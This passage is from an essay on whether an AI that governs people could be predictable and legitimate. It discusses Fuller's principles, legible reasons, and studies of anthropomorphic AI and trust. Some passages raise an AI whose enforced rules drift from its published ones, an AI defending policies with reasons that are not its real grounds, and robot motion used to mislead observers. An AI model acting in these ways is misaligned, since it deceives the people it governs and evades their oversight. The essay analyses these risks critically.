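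Yudkowsky left these conditions out of the AI's initial design because, like the rest of his picture of a pleasant world, they were guesses. People would therefore have no guarantee in advance that the rules would be few or learnable. The rules might not be stable either, because he also wrote that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". This would correct mistakes early, but it would also disrupt the plans of people who had relied on the old rule, before anyone had complained about it.

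### Fuller's eight requirements

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Fuller described an imaginary king, Rex, who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. Each failure corresponds to something a ruler must do to govern through rules. Fuller had human rulers in mind, so the comparisons in the table are judgments about a hypothetical AI.

| Requirement | A very capable AI compared with a legislature |
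|---|---|
| Rules are general and don't single people out | Harder in one respect, because it can foresee whom each rule will hurt |
| Rules are public | Easier, because it can tell everyone about them in their own language |
| Rules apply only to future conduct | Easier, if it foresees problems that a legislature would patch afterwards |
| Rules are clear | Easier, because it can try out each draft on thousands of readers |
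| Rules don't contradict one another | Much easier, because it can check every rule against every other |
| People are able to obey the rules | Easier, because it can estimate what people can do |
| Rules are stable | Uncertain, because it faces no elections but may keep finding improvements |
| Officials act as the rules say | Easier to achieve, but harder for anyone else to verify |

The last requirement matters most, because the others are worth little if the published rules are not the ones in use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, laws set out what citizens must do and how officials should respond to disobedience. A human government has to write its rules down partly because thousands of officials need to read them, so the public and the officials can work from the same text. An AI that enforces its own rules doesn't need a written text, and would publish one only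 for people's benefit. The published rules could then gradually diverge from the ones it enforces without inconveniencing the AI.

*Freedom, Legality, and the Rule of Law* connects Fuller's principles with freedom, because stable and predictable law lets people plan their behaviour around it. It is controversial whether the principles also make law morally better. Raz compared the rule of law to a knife's sharpness, which is useful for good and bad purposes. The course notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Spring 2024* (2024) similarly ask whether someone directing evil henchmen would not also need to follow Fuller's advice. Fuller answered such objections by arguing that even very bad regimes hesitate to write their cruelties into law. A good published code would therefore be only modest evidence that an AI was benevolent.

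Fuller also thought that general rules don't suit every task of government. An AI that shares out water during a drought might have to change its instructions every hour. People could plan around those instructions only if they knew roughly how the AI would set them.

### Reading the whole law in a month

A comment under *Free to Optimize*, which a later participant treats as Yudkowsky's own, proposes a constitutional limit on the length of the law. One person should be able to read all of it in a month, with eight hours of sleep every night and regular bathroom breaks. Suppose this person reads 250 words a minute for 12 hours a day. In 30 days, that comes to

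250 × 60 × 12 × 30 = 5,400,000 words

This is as much as 54 books of 100,000 words each. A 60-page tax code, at 500 words a page, would take two hours of the month to read. The limit is therefore much looser than it sounds. Even if legal prose slowed the reader to 100 words a minute, the limit would be about 2.2 million words. But few people have a month to spare. Someone who read at the faster speed for an hour a day would need 360 days to finish, and legislators would have changed some of the law by then.

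Another commenter liked an old custom, possibly Icelandic, of reciting the entire law aloud before each legislative session. At 150 words a minute for eight hours a day, reciting 5.4 million words would take 75 days, so legislators who had to listen would have a strong reason to keep the law short. The thread also suggests that laws usually grow long because adding a rule is easier than repealing one, and because the people who benefit from a tax deduction care about it far more than anyone else cares about removing it. A benevolent AI would presumably face less of this pressure.

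Yudkowsky wanted people to be able to learn and understand the rules, but the reading test measures only whether they can read them. Someone who has reached page 10,000 will have forgotten most of page 200. Any two rules might also have a combined effect that neither has alone, and the number of pairs grows from 45 with ten rules to 499,500 with 1,000. A person can understand a tax deduction and a housing benefit separately and still not expect that claiming one will cancel the other.

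A strict limit on length could make the law less predictable. One commenter argued that law can be unambiguous, which takes complicated language, or understandable to ordinary people, but not both. Another pointed out that courts and regulators have to settle whatever a statute leaves out. The rule "drive reasonably" is easy to read, but they would have to decide what counts as reasonable. The eighteenth-century philosopher Montesquieu associated very simple laws with despotism and thought legal complexity could protect people's dignity. A short code might likewise leave most decisions to the AI.

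An AI could make a long legal code usable by answering everyone's questions about it in plain language, which would greatly help people who cannot afford a lawyer. But a good lawyer can also tell a client that the government has misread its own law. Nobody could get such independent advice if the AI that writes the rules were also the only one that explains them.

### Short rules that need a judge

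The reader of *Free to Optimize* who warned of a friendly but alien ruler doubted that the rules people want could be simple underneath. A child can learn the rule "Nobody may hurt anyone who has not consented". But suppose the AI builds it into every knife, so that the blade goes blunt before it cuts an unwilling person. The blade has to stay sharp for a surgeon and go blunt for a mugger. The AI would also have to decide about the patient who agreed while delirious and the teenager who wants a scar because of a dare, since the rule doesn't settle these cases.

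Lawyers call a norm of this kind a *standard*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a numerical speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Standards let a decision fit circumstances that no lawmaker foresaw, but Hayek thought one could trace the decline of the rule of law through the spread of such vague formulas. He probably overstated the problem for human courts. Most drivers have a fair idea of what a magistrate would call reasonable, because they would judge it in much the same way. They may not be able to predict what a superintelligence would call reasonable, because it may judge differently.

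The AI could use only precise rules instead of standards. For example, it might let knives work in kitchens, workshops and hospitals and make them go blunt everywhere else. People could plan around such a rule, and the AI would not have to judge consent. But the rule would still let a murderer use a knife in a kitchen, and it would stop a hiker from slicing bread. For a few extreme dangers, a crude rule may do little harm. A rule that nobody can make smallpox requires little judgment and would inconvenience very few people. Crude rules work much worse for fairness between neighbours, so there is good reason to leave such matters to human institutions.

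An AI could also make its standard predictable by following precedent, binding itself to decide like cases alike. A commenter on *Free to Optimize* added that judges who know a ruling will bind later courts have a reason to look for a good rule instead of favouring whoever seems more sympathetic. Another commenter complained that a consistent system keeps repeating its mistakes. For an AI, the harder problem is deciding which cases are alike. If 20 yes-or-no facts can affect whether consent is valid, there are more than a million possible combinations, and 10,000 published decisions would cover less than 1% of them. People can fill the gaps in human case law because they mostly agree with judges about which differences matter. If an AI noticed important differences that people couldn't see, it could follow its precedents faithfully and still make decisions that people couldn't predict.

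Published test cases could at least measure how often an AI's decisions under a rule would surprise people. Before the rule took effect, ordinary people would study worked examples and then forecast the AI's decisions in new cases. A body run by humans would draw the new cases at random so that the AI could not pick easy ones. If people forecast 95% of them correctly, the rule would be fairly predictable, but ten million decisions a year would still include 500,000 that surprised people.

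An AI could go further and give binding answers in advance. A tattooist could ask whether her customer was sober enough to consent, and the AI would reply within seconds. This would remove much of the uncertainty that makes standards hard to plan around. But Yudkowsky recommended gravity as a model because nobody prays to it, and people who consulted the AI before every doubtful act would be doing something like praying.

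Appeals could correct individual mistakes, but only if the second judge might disagree with the first. Another copy of the same AI would probably repeat the error. Human judges might not, and if they could overturn a decision, the AI would no longer hold external authority over that kind of case. Appeal to human judges is the most convincing of these safeguards, but it depends on whether the judges can find out why the AI decided as it did.

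### Reasons that citizens can follow

Fair procedure is usually taken to require a right to hear reasons that respond to the evidence and arguments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron links such procedures to dignity. He argues that applying a law to someone is unlike deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, because a person has a point of view on the matter. A superintelligence might be able to predict everything a person would say at a hearing, and so skip the hearing without losing any information. On Waldron's view, it would still be treating her as a thing rather than as someone with a point of view.

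John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, and that its use requires *public reason*, meaning justifications accessible to all of them. Rost distinguishes two ways a superintelligence could fail to meet this standard. Its reasoning might be *opaque*, because people lack the tools to see it, or *incomprehensible*, because no human could follow it even if all of it were visible. He calls an American tool for predicting reoffending opaque but not incomprehensible, because its developer kept the statistical model secret, though the model was fairly simple. A judge's 200-page opinion is neither, because a diligent reader can get through it.

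Better tools might fix opacity but not incomprehensibility. Rost expects a superintelligence to be incomprehensible because he thinks its advantage would come from reasoning that people cannot follow. His argument overlooks the difference between finding an answer and justifying it. A mathematician may guess a theorem on a hunch she cannot explain, then write a proof that her colleagues can check. An AI might similarly find a policy through reasoning nobody could follow, then defend it with ordinary reasons.

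This reply works only when a short and honest defence exists. A very capable AI might be able to defend almost any policy persuasively, including one it had chosen on other grounds. Citizens could then follow its arguments, but they would not have legible reasoning, because that has to give the actual grounds for the policy.

People may not need to follow every part of a decision, however. Rost cites a philosophical analysis according to which opacity matters only if it prevents citizens from judging whether a decision is morally acceptable. Suppose an AI closes a ferry crossing and reports that this will save about two lives every ten years and add 40 minutes a day to the journeys of 300 people. Residents may not understand the tidal model behind the forecast, but they can still judge whether the trade is worth making. They would also have to watch for losses that the AI's figures leave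 out, such as an islander no longer visiting her mother.

Another option is to require that people understand only the arrangement they are agreeing to. Yudkowsky was willing to consider letting a will that nobody understands run the world, provided that people could understand why they were handing over control. Patients do something similar when they accept an anaesthetic without understanding how it works. But patients normally wake up, and other doctors can investigate when one doesn't. Citizens who couldn't understand any of an AI's later decisions might never notice that it had gone beyond the terms they accepted.

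The philosopher Jürgen Habermas would object to rule by an AI even if every citizen understood and approved of its reasons. In Rost's summary, Habermas requires legitimate law to come from deliberation among free and equal citizens, and a superintelligence isn't one of them. The AI could meet this requirement by submitting proposals that people could debate and were free to ignore, but it would then be advising them rather than governing them.

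### The argument for keeping quiet

When a reader asked what would happen if someone disagreed with the system that acts on humanity's extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky suggested that it might be fitting for the system to say nothing. He worried that if it argued or displayed its reasoning, people would be arguing with a forecast of their own wiser selves, and might invent bad reasons to reject conclusions they would otherwise have reached. He also worried that if people consult the system instead of inventing their own philosophies, it may one day reply that consulting it is the only method they know.

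That reply describes a real logical problem for a system that tries to forecast what people would conclude by thinking for themselves. Suppose that the residents of a town come to believe whatever the system announces. They will agree whether it announces that shared courtyards are better than detached houses or the opposite, so either forecast will come true. Their own thinking no longer gives the system any reason to prefer one answer. Critics of legalism have a milder version of this worry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they fear that too much emphasis on law can shut down independent moral thought and leave people distrustful of their own judgment.

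The argument is strongest for large questions about how to live. It gives the system little reason to withhold its grounds for an ordinary decision, since a ferry owner who is told that her boat has too few life jackets can still decide for herself how to live. Silence also wouldn't reliably make people think for themselves. Yudkowsky observes in *Free to Optimize* that people pray even when there are no gods. They would surely search the acts of a real and silent power for signs of what it wanted, and some would claim to be able to interpret them. Yudkowsky also says that he needs to make his own decisions so that he can one day "grow up and vote", but a voter needs to know what the system has been doing and why.

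The system could explain decisions that affect particular people and keep its wider moral views to itself, at least until people had debated the moral questions on their own. This compromise would work for most licences and fines, but not for decisions based on those moral views. If the system closed a fishery because fish suffer more than people realise, it could not honestly explain the closure without disclosing its moral reasoning.

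### Planning, understanding and contesting

How much explanation people need also depends on what they want to do with it. Suppose Ana needs a licence from the AI to run a ferry. Before she buys a boat, she has to know which boats qualify. She can learn this from a legible rule, such as "two engines and a life jacket for every passenger". Predictable conduct would be almost as useful. If the AI has licensed every boat of the kind she wants for years, she can buy one without knowing why they qualify. A scholarly essay on marine safety would be less useful at this point if it left open whether her boat would qualify.

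If the AI turns her down, she will probably want to know why. She may need only one sentence of reasoning she can follow, for instance that the tide at her crossing is too strong for her engine. She can then buy a bigger engine, choose another crossing or accept the decision. The explanation gives her no power over the result, and a tactful falsehood might satisfy her just as well.

A person needs to know much more to contest an AI's refusal than to predict it. She has to know the rule, the AI's actual grounds and its evidence, since her best argument may be, for example, that the AI used the tide tables for the wrong inlet. She also needs a hearing before someone who can change the decision. Being able to predict the decision doesn't help her contest it, because she may have known for months that she would lose.

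Ana may also need to see other people's files. Suppose that 100 long-standing residents and 100 newcomers apply for licences, and half the boats in each group have a defect. The AI licenses all the sound boats, but it also licenses 40 of the residents' 50 defective boats and only 10 of the newcomers' 50. Every refusal letter names a real defect. Ana, a newcomer, can check her letter and find it accurate. She would have to compare her file with those of accepted applicants to discover that a resident with the same defect would probably have got a licence.

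## Experiments on whether people predict person-like machines better

Ana could have bought her ferry without knowing the AI's reasons, as long as she could forecast whether it would license the boat. The reader of *Free to Optimize* who feared a friendly but alien ruler suggested that people might manage such forecasts if the system seemed like a person. In steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. People have mental habits that suit them to predicting other people.
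2. A system that enforces fair and useful rules may be too complicated for anyone to learn rule by rule.
3. People can still predict a complicated system through these habits if it behaves much as a person would.
4. They apply the habits more readily to something that seems like a person.
5. The system should therefore seem like a person.

The reader did not discuss whether the system would really behave as a person would, but the argument fails if it doesn't.

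A commenter replied that people can predict judges by thinking as they do. This argument relies on *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. K(J) is the length of a full description of the judge, and K(J | H) is the length of what someone with a human mind, H, still has to learn. K(J) is enormous, but K(J | H) may be only a few facts long, such as that this judge is strict about deadlines and lenient with first offenders.

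For an alien mind A, K(A | H) could be almost as large as K(A), since a human mind would contain little that helps describe A. Giving the alien a friendly face changes neither quantity. People would find it easier to predict only if its designers also kept its behaviour close to what a person would do.

Even then, as the same commenter conceded, a machine's greater intelligence limits how well people can predict it. A chess beginner knows exactly what a grandmaster wants and can try to think like one, but she still can't reliably guess the next move, because if she could, she would play as well as the grandmaster. She can only predict that she will lose. Someone living under a superintelligence might likewise be sure that it would make the harbour safer but have no idea whether it would license a particular boat.

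### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave this kind of argument its general form. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the *physical stance* works from the thing's physical makeup and the laws of nature. Someone who takes the *design stance* assumes that it will do what its makers designed it to do, and so can expect an alarm clock set for seven to ring at seven without knowing what is inside. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

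A player who assumes that a chess computer wants to win and can see the board will correctly expect it to move its queen out of danger. No player could predict its moves by tracing the current through its circuits. Dennett calls making such assumptions taking the intentional stance. For him, whether to take it towards something depends on how well it predicts what the thing does, and the thing need not have a humanlike inner life.

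This supports less of the reader's proposal than it might seem. People predict a chess program's moves by treating it as an agent, even though it has no name, face or manner, because it has a clear goal and pursues it sensibly. A first name and a warm voice can lead people to expect more, for example that the system will remember a favour or feel awkward about refusing a friend. Such expectations help people predict each other, but they may be wrong for a machine.

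### When a cue raises only confidence

*Humanizing Machines* (2025), a framework for designing chatbots, proposes that humanlike cues work when they fit what the system can do, what people use it for and the norms of their culture. A friendly greeting or a typing animation can improve trust and usability if the system is competent. The same cues backfire when they suggest more thought or social intelligence than the system reliably has. People may then trust it too much, or judge its mistakes more harshly than a plain machine's.

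An invented example shows why confidence should match accuracy. Suppose Ana has 100 plans that she expects the AI to approve, and it will approve 60 of them. With a plain interface, she is 60% confident about each plan, which is exactly right. Then the AI gets a name, a pleasant voice and a habit of telling her that it sees what she means. Her confidence rises to 85%, but the AI still approves only 60 plans.

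She can start work on a plan before the AI decides. If it approves the plan, the early start earns her $1,000, and if it refuses, she loses $4,000. Starting early therefore pays only if the chance of approval is above 80%. At 60% confidence, she sensibly waits. At 85%, she starts all 100 plans and expects to gain

85 × $1,000 − 15 × $4,000 = $25,000

She actually gets

60 × $1,000 − 40 × $4,000 = −$100,000

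The same change would have helped her if she had been too timid to start any of the 85 plans the AI would have approved. So researchers can't tell whether person-like cues are good for people just from finding that they increase trust. They also have to compare what people expect the system to do with what it does.

### Feeling able to predict

Psychologists have found that wanting to predict something makes people more likely to see it as a person. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) showed 63 people six short videos of a robot, each of which stopped before the robot finished what it was doing. In one, the robot held some dishes and could put them in the drawers or on the counter. One group guessed each ending and earned a dollar for every correct answer, while the other only read the two possible endings. Before seeing what happened, everyone rated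 from 1 to 7 how much the robot had a mind of its own, intentions, desires, consciousness and emotions. The average rating was 2.20 in the group that guessed for money and 1.65 in the other.

Both averages are low, so few participants can have thought the robot was much like a person. The difference still matters because the robot behaved identically for both groups. In another of the experiments, people attributed more of a mind to gadgets when researchers described them as unpredictable than when they described the same gadgets as predictable, and liked the unpredictable ones less. Waytz and colleagues quote David Hume, who thought that people who don't know what causes govern their fortunes imagine invisible powers with feelings and intelligence. If Hume was right, people under a powerful and puzzling AI would probably treat it as a person even if its designers gave it no personality.

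Another experiment tested whether seeing something as a person satisfies the wish to predict it. Forty-two people watched videos of a puppy, a sociable robot, an alarm clock that rolls away when it rings, and moving geometric shapes. They wrote about two of these as if they were people and about the other two as a detached observer would, then rated how well they understood and could predict each one. On a standardised scale, their ratings averaged 0.13 for the things they had described as people and −0.13 for the others.

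These experiments show that thinking of something as a person makes it *feel* more predictable. The researchers acknowledge that they measured perceived, not actual, mastery. Participants did not have to predict what the puppy or the clock would do next. In the robot experiment, some participants made predictions, but the comparison group made none, so the design could not show whether seeing a mind in the robot made predictions more accurate.

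### Trust in a car called Iris

Person-like features can also change how people react to a machine in an emergency. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car. Others had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and the experimenter read them a script about its features. A third group had the same self-driving car, but it was named Iris and a recorded woman's voice spoke a similar script. On the second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit the participant's car, in a crash the researchers had made practically unavoidable and clearly the other driver's fault.

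The researchers measured trust using questionnaires, how much participants' hearts sped up in the crash, and how startled they looked on video. On the combined measure, people trusted Iris more than the nameless self-driving car, and the nameless car more than the ordinary one. The difference between the two self-driving cars came mainly from the bodily reactions and was not statistically significant on the questionnaire alone.

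Iris drove no better than the nameless car, so better driving does not explain the extra trust. That trust might still have been appropriate if people had trusted the nameless car too little. The experiment cannot show whether they did, because participants never predicted what the car would do in particular situations. A calm voice might also relax a driver without changing what she expects the car to do.

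More worryingly for AI authority, participants blamed Iris and its makers less for the crash than they blamed the nameless car and its makers. This leniency was reasonable because the other driver was at fault. Waytz and colleagues could not test whether it would extend to a crash that the car had caused. If it did, people might complain less about the real mistakes of a person-like authority.

### Chatbots in ten countries

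More recent work suggests that making an AI seem like a person does not reliably increase trust in it. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 3,500 people. In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in their own languages for about four minutes. They knew it was a chatbot, and the researchers had told it not to pretend to be human, but almost 68% still rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike.

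When the researchers asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% of participants mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% its grasp of their point of view and 23% its speed. These cues are weak evidence of how a system will make decisions, because a chatbot can reply at a natural pace and still decide in a way no person would.

The second experiment tested four versions of the chatbot on 2,400 people in six countries. The least human-like version had a robot emoji and a neutral, factual style. The most human-like, "Alex", had a human emoji, wrote informally, varied its speed, showed warmth and asked friendly questions. Alex scored about 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale. The difference was clear in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan.

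Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured trust with a survey and with a game in which participants could gain or lose real rewards by trusting the chatbot. The humanlike design did not increase trust everywhere, and design choices that raised trust or engagement in one country could lower them in another. An AI that governed many countries could not assume that one personality would suit them all. The experiment did not test the reader's argument, because participants made no predictions about what the chatbot would do.

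### What people expect a language model to get right

Some experiments compare people's expectations with a model's performance. In one, reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read a model's answers to quiz and exam questions, with its explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They tended to overestimate the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. This is the same pattern as in Ana's example, except that the cue was length instead of a name or a voice.

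The researchers also had the models write explanations that began by expressing low, medium or high confidence. People's estimates became more accurate when the wording matched the probability the model had internally assigned to its answer. Admitting doubt is a fairly person-like way to communicate, and it helped here because it reflected the model's internal state. This is the best experimental support for the reader's idea in this group of studies, but it supports only one honest signal, not a whole personality.

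People also generalise from one success to another, as they do with human experts. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. Someone who sees a model solve a physics problem may expect it to manage simple arithmetic, but not change their estimate of how well it knows Japanese literature.

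When a machine succeeds at one task, people's inference that it will succeed at a similar one is often wrong. Llama-2, a model from Meta, correctly tracked which position each player held in a description of a football match, then failed on an almost identical description. A person who could track the positions in the first description could nearly always do so in the second.

Vafa and colleagues scored eight models by how well people's beliefs matched their answers. If b is a person's belief that the model will be right, and y is 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score before averaging and rescaling is

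yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Confidence therefore earns credit when the model is right, and doubt when it is wrong. A higher α gives more weight to mistakes. Each α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), so the threshold is 50% when α = 1 and 99% when α = 99.

At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 was the most capable model and had the best score, 0.569. At 99%, it had the worst, 0.379, while the small model Alpaca had the best, 0.392. GPT-4's successes had apparently made people too confident about questions it would get wrong. The gap at 99% is small, and the researchers estimated people's beliefs using a statistical model fitted to the survey. Laboratories have since replaced all these language models, so the ranking is out of date. People may still generalise from a machine as if it were a human expert, and this could do more harm where they rely on a system because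 it has been right so often.

### A named assistant and a black box

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, came closest to testing the argument. They had ChatGPT 3.5 and human volunteers solve 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT got 82% right and the average human 67%, but different problems were hard for ChatGPT than for humans. Other participants nevertheless expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that are hard for people. As problems got harder for people, these participants' forecasts for ChatGPT fell about half as steeply as their forecasts for a human.

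The researchers then chose two sets of problems. Humans solved 78% of the easier set and 23% of the harder set, while ChatGPT solved 66% of each. Participants made 60 choices about whether to give a problem to a human or to the AI, and saw after each one whether it had succeeded. At the end, they decided who should handle ten more problems of each kind.

For 59 of the participants, the AI had a name and typed out its answers, and the instructions described it as an agent that did things. The other 58 were given a "black box" and instructions that avoided human references. The best final decision was to give the easier problems to humans and the harder ones to the AI. In the black-box group, 73% chose this, compared with 55% in the group with the humanlike assistant. In the black-box group, 15% gave every problem to the AI, compared with 34% in the humanlike group.

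On average, the best plan would solve 7.8 + 6.6 = 14.4 of the 20 problems, and the AI alone would solve 13.2, so the mistake lost only 1.2 problems. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute it to a belief that works well for people, namely that someone much better than average at hard mathematics is usually better at easy mathematics too. Participants who saw the AI as humanlike were more inclined to conclude that if it beat humans at the hard problems, it must beat them at everything.

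The experiment used small groups, and the researchers picked success rates that would tempt people to overuse the AI. It tested whether people knew where the AI was strong, not whether they could forecast its rulings. But it varied how person-like the same AI seemed and compared people's decisions with the AI's record, and people did worse with the person-like version.

Expecting humanlike behaviour can also make people abandon a good system. In a field experiment, the researchers showed 905 current or expectant parents real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers they saw were equally useless, but some were mistakes that a person might make. Asked which car seat to buy, for example, a chatbot might make a humanlike mistake and explain where to install one, or make a stranger one and recommend a brand of baby food. Of the parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39%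 then asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful. A baby-food answer was much weaker evidence of incompetence in this chatbot than it would have been in a human adviser.

### Predicting a personality one has written

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) tested how well people predict the personality of a chatbot they designed themselves. Eighty Americans wrote instructions for a companion chatbot that would offer emotional support. Before chatting with it, they predicted how strongly it would show traits such as empathy, honesty and *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter or agree too readily. The researchers compared these predictions with scores calculated from the model's internal activity as it processed the instructions.

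The forecasts differed significantly from the scores on 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. Participants expected their companions to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest than they scored, and less sycophantic. Participants were much better at relative judgments. Forecasts and scores were positively correlated on all 15 traits, so a participant who expected an unusually empathetic chatbot tended to get one, though it was less empathetic than expected.

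The scores measure activity in a small model, and nobody checked them against what each chatbot then said to its user. Part of the mismatch may therefore come from the scoring scale. Finding out whether a model's assigned character governs its behaviour at all requires testing the model itself.

Karny and colleagues also tested a remedy by showing some participants a colourful chart of their chatbot's predicted traits before they talked to it. These participants trusted the chatbot more than the control group did, and rated the chart's helpfulness at almost 6 out of 7. But they felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour, and they revised their instructions no more often. The researchers collected the trait forecasts before anyone saw the chart, so the study could not show whether the chart made forecasts more accurate. It did show that an explanation can be popular and increase trust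 without any measured gain in understanding.

### Showing intentions without a personality

Roboticists have tried to make machines easier to understand through their movements alone. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish *predictable* movements from *legible* ones. A movement is predictable if it is what an observer who already knows the robot's goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out from the movement.

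Experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that making a robot's path predictable can conflict with making its goal clear early. For example, a robot arm might reach for the right-hand one of two cups that stand close together. The most predictable path is a straight line, but for most of the way the arm could be heading for either cup. If it swings out to the right, an observer can tell sooner which cup it is reaching for, though the path is less expected.

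In *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), people with no experience of robots judged robot movements that deliberately departed from the expected path. Moderate exaggeration made the robot's intentions clearer, but greater exaggeration confused people and made them less confident that they knew its goal. Dragan (2015) found in *Legible Robot Motion Planning* that legible and predictable movement also helped people and a robot do a physical task together, and increased trust and comfort.

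These robots made their intentions easier to read through their actions, without a name or a friendly manner. An AI in authority could do something similar by taking small, reversible steps towards a new policy, so that people could see where it was heading. The approach works only for goals that people can recognise, and a plan for a city is much harder to recognise than a cup. A robot that can calculate what an observer will infer from its movements can also mislead the observer, and Dragan's thesis extends the same mathematics to deception.

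### Which studies test prediction

Only some of the studies varied how much a system seemed like a person, and only some checked whether people's expectations were accurate.

| Study | Did it vary how person-like the system seemed? | What did it check expectations against? |
|---|---|---|
| Waytz and colleagues, puppy and clock | Yes, by instructing participants | Nothing; it measured felt predictability |
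| Waytz and colleagues, driving simulator | Yes | Nothing; it measured trust, liking and blame |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Yes | Nothing; it measured trust and engagement |
| Steyvers and colleagues | No, it varied length and expressions of doubt | Whether the answers were right |
| Vafa and colleagues | No | Whether the answers were right |
| Dreyfuss and Raux, delegation | Yes | The AI's success on each kind of problem |
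| Karny and colleagues | No, it varied access to a chart | Activity inside the model |
| Dragan and Srinivasa | No, it varied the robot's path | The robot's goal |

Only the delegation experiment did both, and it concerned mathematics problems. A better test of the reader's proposal would have two groups deal with the same decision-making system for several weeks, one applying for permits through a named character and the other through a plain form. Both groups would forecast the system's decisions and state how confident they were, including in some unusual cases, where human intuitions are most likely to fail. The reader would have evidence for the proposal if the first group forecast more accurately, but if that group was only more confident, the personality would be harmful.

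### Objections to machines that seem like people

Dennett came to oppose person-like AI. In a 2023 essay, *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, he compared companies that create artificial people to forgers of money, and wanted the law to punish the companies. He thought that people can hardly help taking the intentional stance towards anything that talks sensibly, and that others could exploit this. His objection is consistent with his earlier work, because the ease that makes the intentional stance useful may also lead people to keep using it after it stops giving good predictions.

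In 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI business, warned about "seemingly conscious AI", meaning AI that imitates consciousness well. He expected many people to come to believe that such systems were conscious, whether or not they were, and to campaign for their rights. He wanted companies to build AI that always presents itself as AI.

The ten-country study gives this concern some support, but also suggests the remedy may be hard to carry out. Three quarters of the participants in the first experiment rated the chatbot as conscious, although it had instructions not to claim human traits. Making it more humanlike in the second experiment had no significant effect on these ratings. Removing the emojis and small talk might therefore do little to stop people from seeing a mind in it. However, fewer than 0.5% of participants mentioned consciousness when explaining in their own words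 why the chatbot seemed human, so the ratings may not reflect a firm belief.

Critics also worry that people who grow fond of a system may rely on it for tasks it does badly, or find it hard to resist its attempts to persuade them. Karny and colleagues cite reports of teenagers who took their own lives after intense relationships with AI companions, though such reports cannot show how much the humanlike design contributed. They also cite research in which training language models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable. If that holds more widely, making an AI more likeable could also make it less reliable.

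Attachment to an AI also raises a political problem if the AI has authority. People can leave a companion app, at least in principle, but not an AI that governs them. Residents who were fond of it might feel disloyal complaining, and the AI could not easily tell their affection from considered approval.

Governments have begun to regulate humanlike design. China's rules on humanlike AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. That month, the *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike custom agents as the rules approached.

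A ban on everything person-like would also remove some useful signals, such as the expressions of doubt that made people's estimates more accurate. Regulators could instead judge each cue by whether it helps people predict what a system will do. An AI could tell Ana when it is unsure whether her engine can cope with the tide, without having a name or claiming to care about her.

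## Tests of whether an AI's character and explanations match its behaviour

Ana can rely on an AI's admissions of doubt, kindly manner or stated reasons only if they match how it behaves. Researchers can't yet test this on an AI that governs anyone, but they can test language models, which already have characters, give reasons and come with published rules of conduct.

### How a language model acquires a character

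Engineers usually build a language model in two stages. In the first, *pre-training*, they train a neural network to predict how text continues, using a huge collection of books, articles, computer code and online conversations. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, the network has to learn something about multiplication. To continue a story, it has to keep track of what the characters know and want. In an example from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The model continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference.

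A network that can do this can write in the voice of a physicist, an internet troll or a fictional robot. Each character is called a *persona*. In *post-training*, developers concentrate on one persona, the "Assistant". They give the network conversations between a user and the Assistant, and adjust it so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think that post-training mostly selects and refines one of the personas the network has already learned to simulate. They compare the network to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. If they are right, people can predict much of what an AI assistant will do by asking what that character would do.

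The reader of *Free to Optimize* had imagined an alien mind behind a person-like front. On this account, the likeness to a person could go deeper, because the network represents the Assistant using concepts it learned from text about people. People who predicted the Assistant the way they predict one another would then be relying on a real similarity.

### Why some developers want a human-like character

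*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and Anthropic also uses it in training. According to Anthropic, Claude helps turn the text into practice conversations and rank possible replies, and the company can train later versions of Claude on the results. The document uses terms such as "virtue" and "wisdom" for Claude, partly because Anthropic expects a model trained on human text to reason with human concepts anyway, and partly because it thinks some human-like qualities may be desirable.

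One of the reasons Anthropic gives in Claude's constitution is close to the reader's worry. People have experience of human-like minds and very little of alien ones, and Anthropic is wary of moving further from the human kind than it has to. It also wants Claude to have a stable identity, which it expects to make Claude's behaviour more predictable.

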